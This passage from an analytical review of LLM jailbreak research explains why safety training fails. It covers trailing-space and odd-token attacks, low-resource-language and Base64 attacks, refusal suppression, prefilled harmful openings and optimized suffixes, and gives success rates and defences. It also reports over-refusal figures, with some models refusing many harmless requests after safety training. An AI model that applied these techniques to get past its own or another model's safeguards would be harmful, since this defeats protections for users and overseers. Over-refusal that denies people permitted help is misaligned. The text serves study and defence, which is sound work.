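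If this is right, adding the space should make models start their answers with numbers. None of the models did this without the space, but many did with it. The main exceptions were Llama 2 and Llama 3, the models that kept refusing. The space also replaced most of the likely first tokens in the affected models, but it hardly changed the 100 most likely first tokens for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The count of lone spaces predicts a particular type of first token, and that prediction could have turned out wrong. The emoji study has no such test, because a count of toxic pages doesn't predict what a model will write after an emoji.

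The model associates a lone space with lists, not with harmful content. Removing all scams and pornography from the corpus would leave this association intact, because numbers also follow lone spaces in harmless text.

*Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) supports the part of the argument about tokenizers, though its example is unrelated to safety. It describes StarCoder, a code-writing model whose tokenizer often merges a line break with the spaces that follow it. When a prompt ended in a bare line break, the model might stop without completing the function. It passed 27.2% of a set of JavaScript tasks, and 44.0% after a correction for the misplaced token boundary.

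### What the list explanation leaves out

Lists can't be the full explanation. Lin and colleagues say that numbers were less dominant in the models' answers than in the corpus. In their worked example for Falcon, the most likely first token after the space is a line break, at 87%, and no number is among the top three. Vicuna's published answer to a request for fake news opens with a headline.

A model can start a list without complying. ChatGLM answered a request about committing identity theft with a numbered list of advice that begins by calling it a serious crime and telling people to protect their personal information. A search for stock refusal phrases could easily count that answer as a successful jailbreak.

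A bigger difficulty is that many other characters also work, including single letters, which don't normally introduce numbered lists. The smaller Vicuna model answered between 7% and 91% of requests depending on the punctuation mark used, and 100% with some single letters. MPT barely reacted to the space but answered nearly every request after almost any lone letter.

Probably an unfamiliar ending makes the refusal fragile, and the usual context of the added token influences what replaces it. Post-training may have taught these models to refuse only directly after the exact end of the template, so that any extra token there interferes, but this alone doesn't explain why a tab or a colon had so little effect on Vicuna. One could test the combined explanation by using the corpus to predict how well each character works, but Lin and colleagues checked such a prediction only for the space.

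They also give a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on the corpus at all. Attention at the last position of the input gives each earlier position *j* the weight

weight on *j* = exp(sᵀHx_j) / Σ_r exp(sᵀHx_r)

where s is the vector for the added token, x_j is the vector at position *j*, H is a matrix of learned weights, and the sum runs over all positions, including the last. Suppose that sᵀHx_j is zero for every token that matters to the decision to refuse. Each of those tokens then has a numerator of 1. Making s longer increases exp(sᵀHs), which is part of the denominator, so the weight on those tokens shrinks towards zero.

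The proof shows that a suitable vector exists if H is positive definite (which makes sᵀHs positive for any nonzero s) and there are few enough critical tokens. It doesn't show that the vector for a space resembles it, and it covers only one attention step, whereas a real model has many. The proof therefore gives a reason why one added token could matter so much, but it doesn't explain why a space does.

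Nobody has pretrained a model on a changed corpus to see whether the effect disappears. The association comes from both the text and the tokenizer, so a different tokenizer, such as one that merges digits with the spaces before them, might remove it without any change to the text.

### Why Vicuna broke and Llama 2 didn't

The most informative comparison in the study is between Vicuna and the Llama 2 chatbot, which share the same pretrained model. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, the version of Vicuna that Lin and colleagues tested is Llama 2 fine-tuned to imitate about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT. Meta did the post-training for the Llama 2 chatbot in the table.

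The two chatbots thus share an architecture, a tokenizer, a pretraining corpus and even a pretraining run, which rules out chance differences between runs. Yet with the added space, the 7B version of Vicuna answered all 100 requests and Llama 2 answered none. Both chatbots started with whatever Llama 2 learned about lone spaces in pretraining, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards.

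Lin and colleagues found a likely reason. With its normal template, Llama 2 begins every answer by generating a single space, which they infer it learned to do in Meta's fine-tuning. Adding a space to the end of the template only supplies the token the model would have generated anyway, and the model continues with words.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning two copies of the smaller Vicuna model on 1,000 examples from LIMA, a small set of instructions and answers. One copy got the examples unchanged, and the other got them with a space in front. After the stray space, the first copy failed to refuse 99% of the time and the second 23%. Changing the formatting in a small amount of post-training removed most of the weakness without changing the pretraining.

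The protection was narrow, since other punctuation marks still worked on the retrained copy. Llama 2 was also vulnerable to single characters, with a few non-Latin letters raising its non-refusal rate to between 10% and 37%.

The comparison between the two chatbots has one flaw. Llama 2's template included instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's only included instructions to give helpful, detailed and polite answers. These instructions could explain some of the gap. They can't be essential, because Llama 3 had no such instructions and still reached only 3%. The experiment with LIMA also avoids the problem, as long as both copies used the same template.

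So the association with lists seems to be real, but whether it matters depends on post-training. This resembles the "both needed" pattern in the worked example, with post-training in place of architecture. A habit learned in pretraining can displace a refusal, but only if post-training hasn't prepared the model for that token in that position.

### What a vocabulary reveals about hidden text

Researchers can count what follows a token in C4, but not in GPT-4o's training data, which is undisclosed. GPT-4o's tokenizer is public, though, and offers some clues. Byte-pair encoding keeps only frequent strings whole, so a long phrase in the vocabulary must have been common in the text used to fit the tokenizer.

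Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, applied this reasoning to the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later models, including GPT-5. The vocabulary has more than 1,600 tokens with at least three Chinese characters. A team of Chinese speakers examined these tokens and labelled 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 about online gambling and 219 about adult content.

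These figures depend on how the tokens were labelled. The definition covers anything "undesirable, uncommon, or useless", including harmless phrases such as "watch online". The reported share of long tokens about pornography or gambling is more than 23% in the abstract that Zhang, Wang and colleagues published at a conference in November 2025, but more than 40% in the preprint of the same paper.

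Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much polluted text there was. The tokenizer numbers its tokens roughly in the order it creates them, starting with the most frequent, so a token's number hints at its frequency. They fitted a curve of the form

frequency ≈ a × (token number)^b

with a negative exponent b, using open corpora in which they could count the tokens. For mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with a true figure of 2.14%.

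Zhang, Wang and colleagues then applied their method to one GPT-4o token, the name of an adult-film actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and fitted a new tokenizer. Her name was token 181,497 in the new tokenizer, close to its actual number of 185,946. This makes the estimate plausible, but they acknowledge that they could not verify it.

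The estimate also assumes that the tokenizer's training text matched the model's. If a string was common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's, it has its own token, but the model has hardly learned what to do with it. Land and Bartolo (2024) study these "under-trained" tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*.

Land and Bartolo find candidate under-trained tokens by looking at each token's embedding, the list of values that represents it in the model. Training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear in the text, while those of absent tokens tend to stay small or drift in a common direction. They then prompt the model to repeat each candidate, and count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained by this test.

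A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's can leave many more tokens under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens out of 993 candidates in GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same corpus as its tokenizer. OLMo, which uses essentially the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178.

The polluted Chinese tokens behave somewhat like under-trained ones. GPT-4o correctly explained 44% of them and repeated 54%, compared with 88% and 96% of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary has no polluted tokens, repeated all of the same phrases.

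Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the phrases were common in pretraining but missing from later training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have filtered out much of this text after fitting the tokenizer. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a pair of open models, describes a tokenizer that extends GPT-4o's and a pretraining corpus filtered for harmful content. The filter focused on hazardous biological knowledge, so it may have missed gambling adverts, but this example shows that a vocabulary can contain tokens from text that the model never saw.

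Some of the spam did end up in the training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 analysis, concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. One commenter objected that the analysis picked out tokens by the size of their embeddings, which depends on many things besides the training data.

### Do strange tokens make models comply?

None of this shows that polluted tokens weaken refusals, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked models to explain and repeat the tokens but didn't put them in harmful requests. A model that can't explain a phrase may be no more willing to help with a crime.

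Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens, a group that includes under-trained tokens, can get past the safety training of many models. Editing the tokens' embeddings lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%.

A follow-up, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), isolates the role of the token more cleanly. The researchers put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and on average 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. They then gave the models the same text, but replaced most of the glitch tokens with sequences of ordinary tokens that spell the same string. The rate fell to 6.1%. The wording and the weights were the same, so the difference must come from how the text was split into tokens.

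Tang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave unsafe answers to the requests without glitch tokens, so it is unclear how much of the original 23.4% the tokens caused. They also define glitch tokens very broadly. A token counts if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary in the ten models they examined meets that definition. Many of these tokens are probably just awkward fragments of words or code.

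The lone space and the under-trained token therefore point to different causes. The model has learned from many examples to associate the space strongly with numbers, whereas it has learned too little about the under-trained token. A polluted Chinese token could weaken a refusal in either way, or not at all, and its presence in the vocabulary isn't enough to tell which. Researchers could at least test whether the token itself makes a difference by giving a model the same harmful request twice, with the phrase encoded first as one token and then as several.

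## Gaps between what pretraining teaches and what safety training covers

Pretraining covers nearly everything people write online, including rare languages, codes and emojis, but safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. The coverage gap consists of inputs that a model learned to understand in pretraining but did not learn to refuse in safety training. These inputs can weaken a refusal even if their tokens had no association with harmful text in the training data. If a jailbreak works because of this gap, cleaning the training data or changing the network design would not necessarily stop it.

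### Two ways for safety training to fail

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks can work through what they called mismatched generalization. The model can follow instructions in some unusual inputs that its safety training doesn't cover, so it answers as if the request were harmless.

They also proposed that safety training can fail because of competing objectives, even when the request is in plain English. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For instance, it might ask the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic acceptance. That instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation.

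Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were among the best models of spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. When told to begin its reply by accepting the request, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Forbidding the usual refusal words worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. This is decent evidence for competing objectives, because the content of the extra instruction mattered, not just its presence. The sample is small, though, and 22% is only seven requests.

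The main example of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied 34% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied 3% of the time, and 91% of its answers were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the code. So the weakness appeared only in a model capable enough to understand the input.

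Encoding only the request or only the answer did little, however. Of the 32 requests, three succeeded when only the request was encoded, two when only the answer was, and one when neither was. If GPT-4 had never learned to refuse coded requests, encoding the request should have been enough. The coded answer probably helped by making the usual opening of a refusal less likely, which is closer to competing objectives. The two failures are therefore hard to separate even in the standard example. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, because they had no access to the models' training data.

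They predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, since new abilities create new inputs for safety training to cover. They also suggested that fixing competing objectives might require building human values into pretraining. More recent results only partly support the prediction about larger models. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used ten publicly known jailbreaks to put harmful requests in many languages to open models. The attack success rate was below 0.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, but about 31% for both sizes of Apertus, a Swiss model. The usual order of training, with safety training after pretraining, can thus protect well against known jailbreaks. But Qwen also refused 31% of harmless requests presented in the same way, and GPT-OSS refused 56%.

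In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that used role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. It also refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other jailbreaks worked.

### Understood but not refused

The coverage account predicts that a jailbreak will work best when the input is moderately familiar to the model. If the model can't read the input, it can't give a useful answer, and if the input is close enough to the safety training data, the model refuses. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read Base64 well enough to give useful answers. GPT-4 often had the same problem with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and 62% of its answers were unclear.

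Emojis fit this account too, since the models that best recognised harmful intent in emojis were also the easiest to jailbreak with them. Languages offer a better test because there are many of them, with vastly different amounts of web text. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Refusals may carry over better to Belarusian because it is closely related to Russian, which is common online, even though Tajik has more native speakers.

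Gaps in coverage can involve local context as well as language. Neuwinger and colleagues made two versions of each harmful request, one with generic harmful terms and one naming local groups, events or institutions. When the rest of the wording was the same, the two versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they elicited were the same. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also argues, from tests in four African languages, that English safety training transfers poorly when people express harm in local terms.

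### Where the language gap comes from

In *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's harmful rate was between 0% and 2% in nine high-resource languages, which have plenty of text online, and between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource ones. This rate leaves out irrelevant answers:

harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

In Hausa, for example, 76% of GPT-4's answers were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so it gave a harmful answer to about 24% of all requests.

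To find where the gap comes from, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on safety examples translated equally into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table compares the resulting harmful rates, in percent, with those of the pretrained model and Meta's chatbot.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
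| Fine-tuned on the translated examples | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's chatbot | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |
| Extra multilingual pretraining, then fine-tuned | 55.0 | 68.2 | 13.2 |

The safety gap between common and rarer languages barely exists after pretraining and appears mainly during safety training. Shen and colleagues still attribute it to pretraining. Every language had the same safety examples, so they rule out unequal safety data and conclude that the model learned too little of the rarer languages during pretraining.

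This is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. A model that has only been pretrained rarely refuses in any language, so switching to Hausa can't reduce its refusals by much. We would therefore expect a small gap in the top row wherever the problem comes from. That gap is also based on relatively few answers, because only 33% of the pretrained model's answers in high-resource languages were relevant, and 25% in low-resource ones.

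The bottom row shows a more direct test, in which Shen and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, leaving the gap unchanged. The extra text may have been too little or of the wrong kind, but the result doesn't show that more pretraining closes the gap.

Another result suggests that the safety training itself worked badly in low-resource languages. Reinforcement learning needs a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The team's reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance. The chatbot therefore got almost no useful feedback in low-resource languages, even though they had the same number of examples. *MPO* (2025) reports a related pattern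 in three later models, whose preference for safe answers over unsafe ones was weaker in languages with less text.

### Failing to recognise harm, or failing to refuse it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it internally without refusing. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these explanations in three open models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that each make up more than 1% of a large web crawl, but 43.9% in languages that each make up less than 0.1%.

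The team then looked at the models' activations, the values the network computes as it reads a prompt. They subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts in high-resource languages from the average for harmful prompts in those languages, which gave a direction associated with harm. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations extended in that direction. In most of the languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time.

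Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range associated with refusal. Artificially strengthening the direction restored many of the refusals. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often detect harm in low-resource languages but fail to refuse.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the comparison was too easy because the harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones, so a score could separate them by style alone. They ran a similar test with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as ones that use violent words in an innocent sense. They report the probability that a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching to the harder comparison lowered this probability from 1.000 to 0.993 for French,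 but from 0.977 to 0.561 for Amharic.

Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main reason, though it could blur such fine distinctions. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had translations of about equal measured quality, but the probability fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Tokenizers may contribute, since the loss tended to be larger in languages whose words split into more tokens. Hindi is an exception, because its loss was only 0.069 even though Qwen's tokenizer splits Hindi words into about as many tokens as Amharic ones. With nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of scarce training text.

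These findings are compatible. In rare languages, the models seem to keep a crude signal that separates blatant harm from everyday requests, but lose much of the finer distinction. The crude signal should be enough for them to refuse blatantly harmful requests, so jailbreaks in these languages still work partly because the models fail to act on it. But making the models more sensitive to this signal would probably cause them to refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

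### Safety training can close most of the gap

The fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues did little for low-resource languages, but later methods have done much better. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher. One copy receives a harmful request in both English and another language, reasons about it in English, and answers in the other language. A second copy receives the request only in the other language and learns to match the first copy's predictions, so nobody has to write example answers.

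The training used English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. It lowered the success rate of Swahili attacks on Llama 3 8B from 69.5% to 4.1%, even though it included no Swahili. The rate for Qwen3-8B was still 63.8% after training, but Qin and colleagues count invalid text as a successful attack. Invalid text made up 57.1 percentage points of that rate, and unsafe answers only 6.7. The attack success rate therefore combines failures to refuse with failures to write the language. Llama could already write usable Swahili and mainly needed to apply its English refusals there, while Qwen's main problem was that it could not write Swahili well.

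Neuwinger and colleagues show how much the gap now varies between models. They translated 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, into 59 languages. They then measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of similar but harmless requests that the models refused.

| Model | English originals | Translations | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
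| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo has a clear language gap, Qwen has essentially none, and Llama is easier to attack in English. A language gap is therefore not inevitable, but this comparison can't isolate the cause because the models differ in data, design and training.

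The team also gave several models extra safety training. For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, the average attack success rate across languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, with no new pretraining. Languages missing from the safety data improved almost as much as those in it. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, and the model's score on a set of school math problems fell from 83.0% to 76.2%. The rise in refusals may look worse than it is, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless request was harmless.

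Partly because their safety training failed, Shen and colleagues inferred that pretraining caused the language gap. But these later results show that the training may have failed simply because the method was poor. The gap most likely requires both pretraining that covers some languages thinly and safety training that doesn't compensate.

### A mathematical account of jailbreaks

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) offer a theory of why harmful answers survive safety training. They split each prompt into a concept (its information content) and a query (the instruction around it). In a request to explain how to bake a cake, the cake tutorial is the concept and "Tell me how to" is part of the query. A jailbreak changes the query but keeps the harmful concept.

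This split fits role play better than it fits emojis or translation, because those also change how the concept is written. Including them requires treating a concept as a meaning rather than a particular piece of text, and assuming that the model recovers the same meaning from the original and the rewritten version.

The theory compares a model's answers with those in an idealised world that the corpus samples from. For each prompt, the world and the model each have a probability distribution over possible answers. The imitation error is the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. It ranges from 0 for perfect imitation to 1 for no overlap.

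Let α be the share of prompts in the pretraining distribution that have a harmful concept. The first theorem states that, with high probability,

expected error on harmful prompts ≤ (training error + generalization term) / α

The generalization term accounts for the difference between the training prompts and the distribution they came from. It equals √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2n), where n is the number of training prompts, KL measures how far training moved the distribution over models from its starting point, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

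The division by α follows from averaging. The overall error is α times the error on harmful prompts plus (1 − α) times the error on the rest. Since the second term can't be negative, the error on harmful prompts is at most the overall error divided by α.

Suppose the numerator is 0.02. If α = 0.1, the expected error on harmful prompts is at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. If at least 90% of the world's answers to such prompts are harmful, then at least 70% of the model's answers are harmful on average. If α = 0.01, the bound is 2, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. Reducing the share of harmful text this far therefore removes the guarantee that the model will imitate it, though the model still might. Experiments are needed to show what happens when developers remove such text.

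This theorem concerns plain requests to a pretrained model. It explains how a model becomes able to give harmful answers, but not why rewording a request elicits them after safety training.

A further theorem deals with jailbreaks. Su and colleagues call a model's response to a prompt harmful if the total probability of harmful answers reaches some small threshold p, since an attacker would then need about 1/p tries to get one. They assume that an attacker can reword the query to shift the answer probabilities by up to a distance ε. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

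1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with ε and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. The number γ measures how tightly safety training concentrates models in the region that is too safe for the attacker to reach, compared with spreading them evenly.

If a = 2, then 1 − Φ(a) is about 0.023. With γ = 1, a jailbreak exists with a probability of at least 97.7%. With γ = 10 the minimum is 77%, and with γ = 50 it is below zero, so there is no guarantee. Su and colleagues title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but it guarantees a jailbreak only if safety training hasn't concentrated the model strongly enough in the safe region. The theorem also assumes that rewording can shift the probabilities by ε, which is much of what an account of jailbreaks should explain.

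### Do harmful answers remain in the model?

The theorem depends on another premise, that safety training leaves harmful answers within the model's range, making them improbable but not impossible. Su and colleagues trace this to a penalty in the usual reinforcement learning, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its earlier version. The best solution to that training problem has the form

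new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If a harmful answer's reward is lower than a refusal's by 10β, its probability relative to the refusal shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, but it doesn't reach zero.

In that literal sense, the premise is almost trivially true, because a language model gives every string some probability, including nonsense. But the theorem also requires most answers in the model's range to be meaningful, so the range must exclude very improbable strings. Whether it still includes harmful answers then depends on the sampling settings as well as the model's training.

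Experiments show that models usually keep the ability to give harmful answers after safety training. Ivanova removed a model's refusal direction, the direction in its activations that governs whether it refuses, and the attack success rate in Belarusian rose from 16% to 91%. Removing a direction can't teach a model anything about crime, so the model must already have been able to give the harmful answers. But the intervention changes the network's computation, so it doesn't show that an attacker could get the same answers through wording alone.

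Su and colleagues also tried a modified preference tuning method. For harmful requests, it compares the new model with how the old model behaves when reminded to be safe. The average attack success rate on HarmBench was 37.0%, compared with 42.0% under standard tuning, and the rate was lower for every attack tested. A quality score for ordinary conversation was also slightly lower, at 6.6 out of 10 instead of 6.8. The drop in attack success is consistent with the theory, but any training that favours safe answers more strongly might produce a gain of this size.

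### Training models to ignore the wrapping

If the problem is coverage, extending a model's existing refusals to more inputs should fix it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a method that does this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak, such as role play or a long list of innocent tasks. They then trained the model to give the wrapped request the same refusal it had given the plain one. Training used only about 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

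The table shows the results, in percent, before and after training. The harmful requests come from ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the harmless ones that look harmful come from XSTest and part of WildJailbreak.

| Model | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 → 2.9 | 47.2 → 8.4 | 89.5 → 77.9 | 98.1 → 73.1 |
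| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 → 11.0 | 55.5 → 18.4 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 97.1 → 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 → 33.7 | 51.4 → 20.3 | 89.5 → 86.0 | 98.1 → 92.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 → 3.5 | 44.4 → 17.4 | 74.4 → 72.1 | 93.3 → 90.5 |

The large drops support the coverage account, because the models already had suitable refusals and only had to learn to use them more widely. They also count against the idea that competing objectives require a new approach to pretraining, since many of the wrappers exploited the conflict between objectives. However, some types of jailbreak in the test were also in the training data, so part of the improvement may come from recognising familiar wrappers.

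After training, Gemini declined about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%, which suggests that it had to some extent learned to refuse requests because of their wrapping as well as the harm inside it. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out examples that teach a model to answer such requests, and expect adding them to help. With a variant of the training that matched the model's internal activations instead of its answers, Gemini still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests, but attack success on ClearHarm fell only to 52.2%.

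The success of this training doesn't prove that gaps in safety training caused the weakness. If a model had learned from scam emails to comply whenever it saw a certain emoji, examples of refusals could override that habit just as well as they could fill a gap.

The habit might even remain in the network. Irpan and colleagues adjusted only the attention weights, not the token embeddings, so their training would not have changed anything that pretraining had stored in the embedding of an emoji, a stray space or a Swahili word.

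## Explanations from the workings of the network

Any jailbreak that turns a refusal into an answer has to change something inside the network. Researchers have traced several such changes, which depend on training as well as the transformer design.

A fairly easy way to check whether a network's design forces a mechanism is to keep the design and change the training. If the mechanism then weakens, the design did not force it, though it may have allowed it. Researchers have run this kind of experiment for several of the mechanisms.

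### Attention and optimized suffixes

Some jailbreaks append a string of apparent gibberish, found by a computer search, to a harmful request. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines about 1,200 of these suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The search for each suffix used a single request, yet most suffixes worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

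The researchers first located where a suffix has its effect. The chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. When the researchers stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly every successful jailbreak failed, while blocking the suffix's other routes had much less effect. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output at those positions from a successful prompt into a failed one, which made most of the failures succeed.

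Next they measured how much each part of the prompt contributes. At every layer, attention adds a vector to the last position before the answer, and that vector is a sum of contributions from the tokens so far. The dominance of a group of tokens is

dominance = (group's contribution · total) / ‖total‖²

where the dot is the dot product, and the scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 1), the request contributes (1, −1) and nothing else contributes. The total is (5, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of (4 × 5 + 1 × 0) / 25 = 0.8 and the request has 0.2.

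Optimized suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other text the team appended to the same requests, which included historical facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all the total. More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20, though this leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained. The trend held even among attempts the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

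Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that shrinks the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's message to the final template tokens to a tenth of their size, with no retraining. The table shows the effect, in percent, on attack success and on two tests of general ability, AlpacaEval (quality of ordinary answers) and MMLU (knowledge).

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
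|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

This is good evidence that dominance helps cause these jailbreaks. The dominance follows partly from the design, since tokens share a fixed total of attention, as in the mathematical argument by Lin and colleagues. But which tokens get the most attention depends on weights the model learned.

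The finding also covers only transformers and one family of suffixes. The mechanism probably explains little about jailbreaks that swap a word for an emoji, because they add no long suffix that could crowd out the request.

### Early commitment

The stray space that Lin and colleagues studied seemed to work by changing how the answer began. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer and leaves the rest largely as it was after pretraining.

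"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports tests on models that had no safety training. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When their responses were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught the models that a refusal usually follows such an opening. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words likely.

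Chatbots do seem to have learned this shortcut. Llama 2's chat version began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. On a set of harmful answers, the chat models' predictions also differed from those of their pretrained versions far more over the first few tokens than later on.

The weakness is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two factors:

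P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose safety training lowers the probability that a model begins a harmful answer to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it continues one at 0.9. The probability of a full harmful answer is the product, 0.0009. But if anything causes the model to begin with the harmful opening, that probability rises to 0.9. When given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat version completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, and when given 40 tokens, 57.0% of the time.

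Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model anything deeper. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalises it for how it would continue from one.

They then filled this gap by fine-tuning the Llama 2 chatbot on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Attacks that supplied the opening of the answer had succeeded 42% to 57% of the time, and now succeeded 3% to 5% of the time. The success rate of optimized suffixes on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's score for ordinary answers fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

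The fine-tuned model had the same architecture, so the architecture can't be what keeps refusals shallow. The model also resisted most suffixes with the same attention design, which suggests that this design doesn't fully explain why suffixes work. More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reported that its staged safety training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference tuning at positions 20 to 100 of the answer, on average across three models.

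### Why a model keeps going

None of this explains why a model continues a harmful answer even when it can detect that the request is harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined this in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, using answers whose opening words the model did not write. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a compliant opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

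Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmful requests that the four models answered averaged between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 means harmful. In the smallest model, harmless requests averaged about 0.06.

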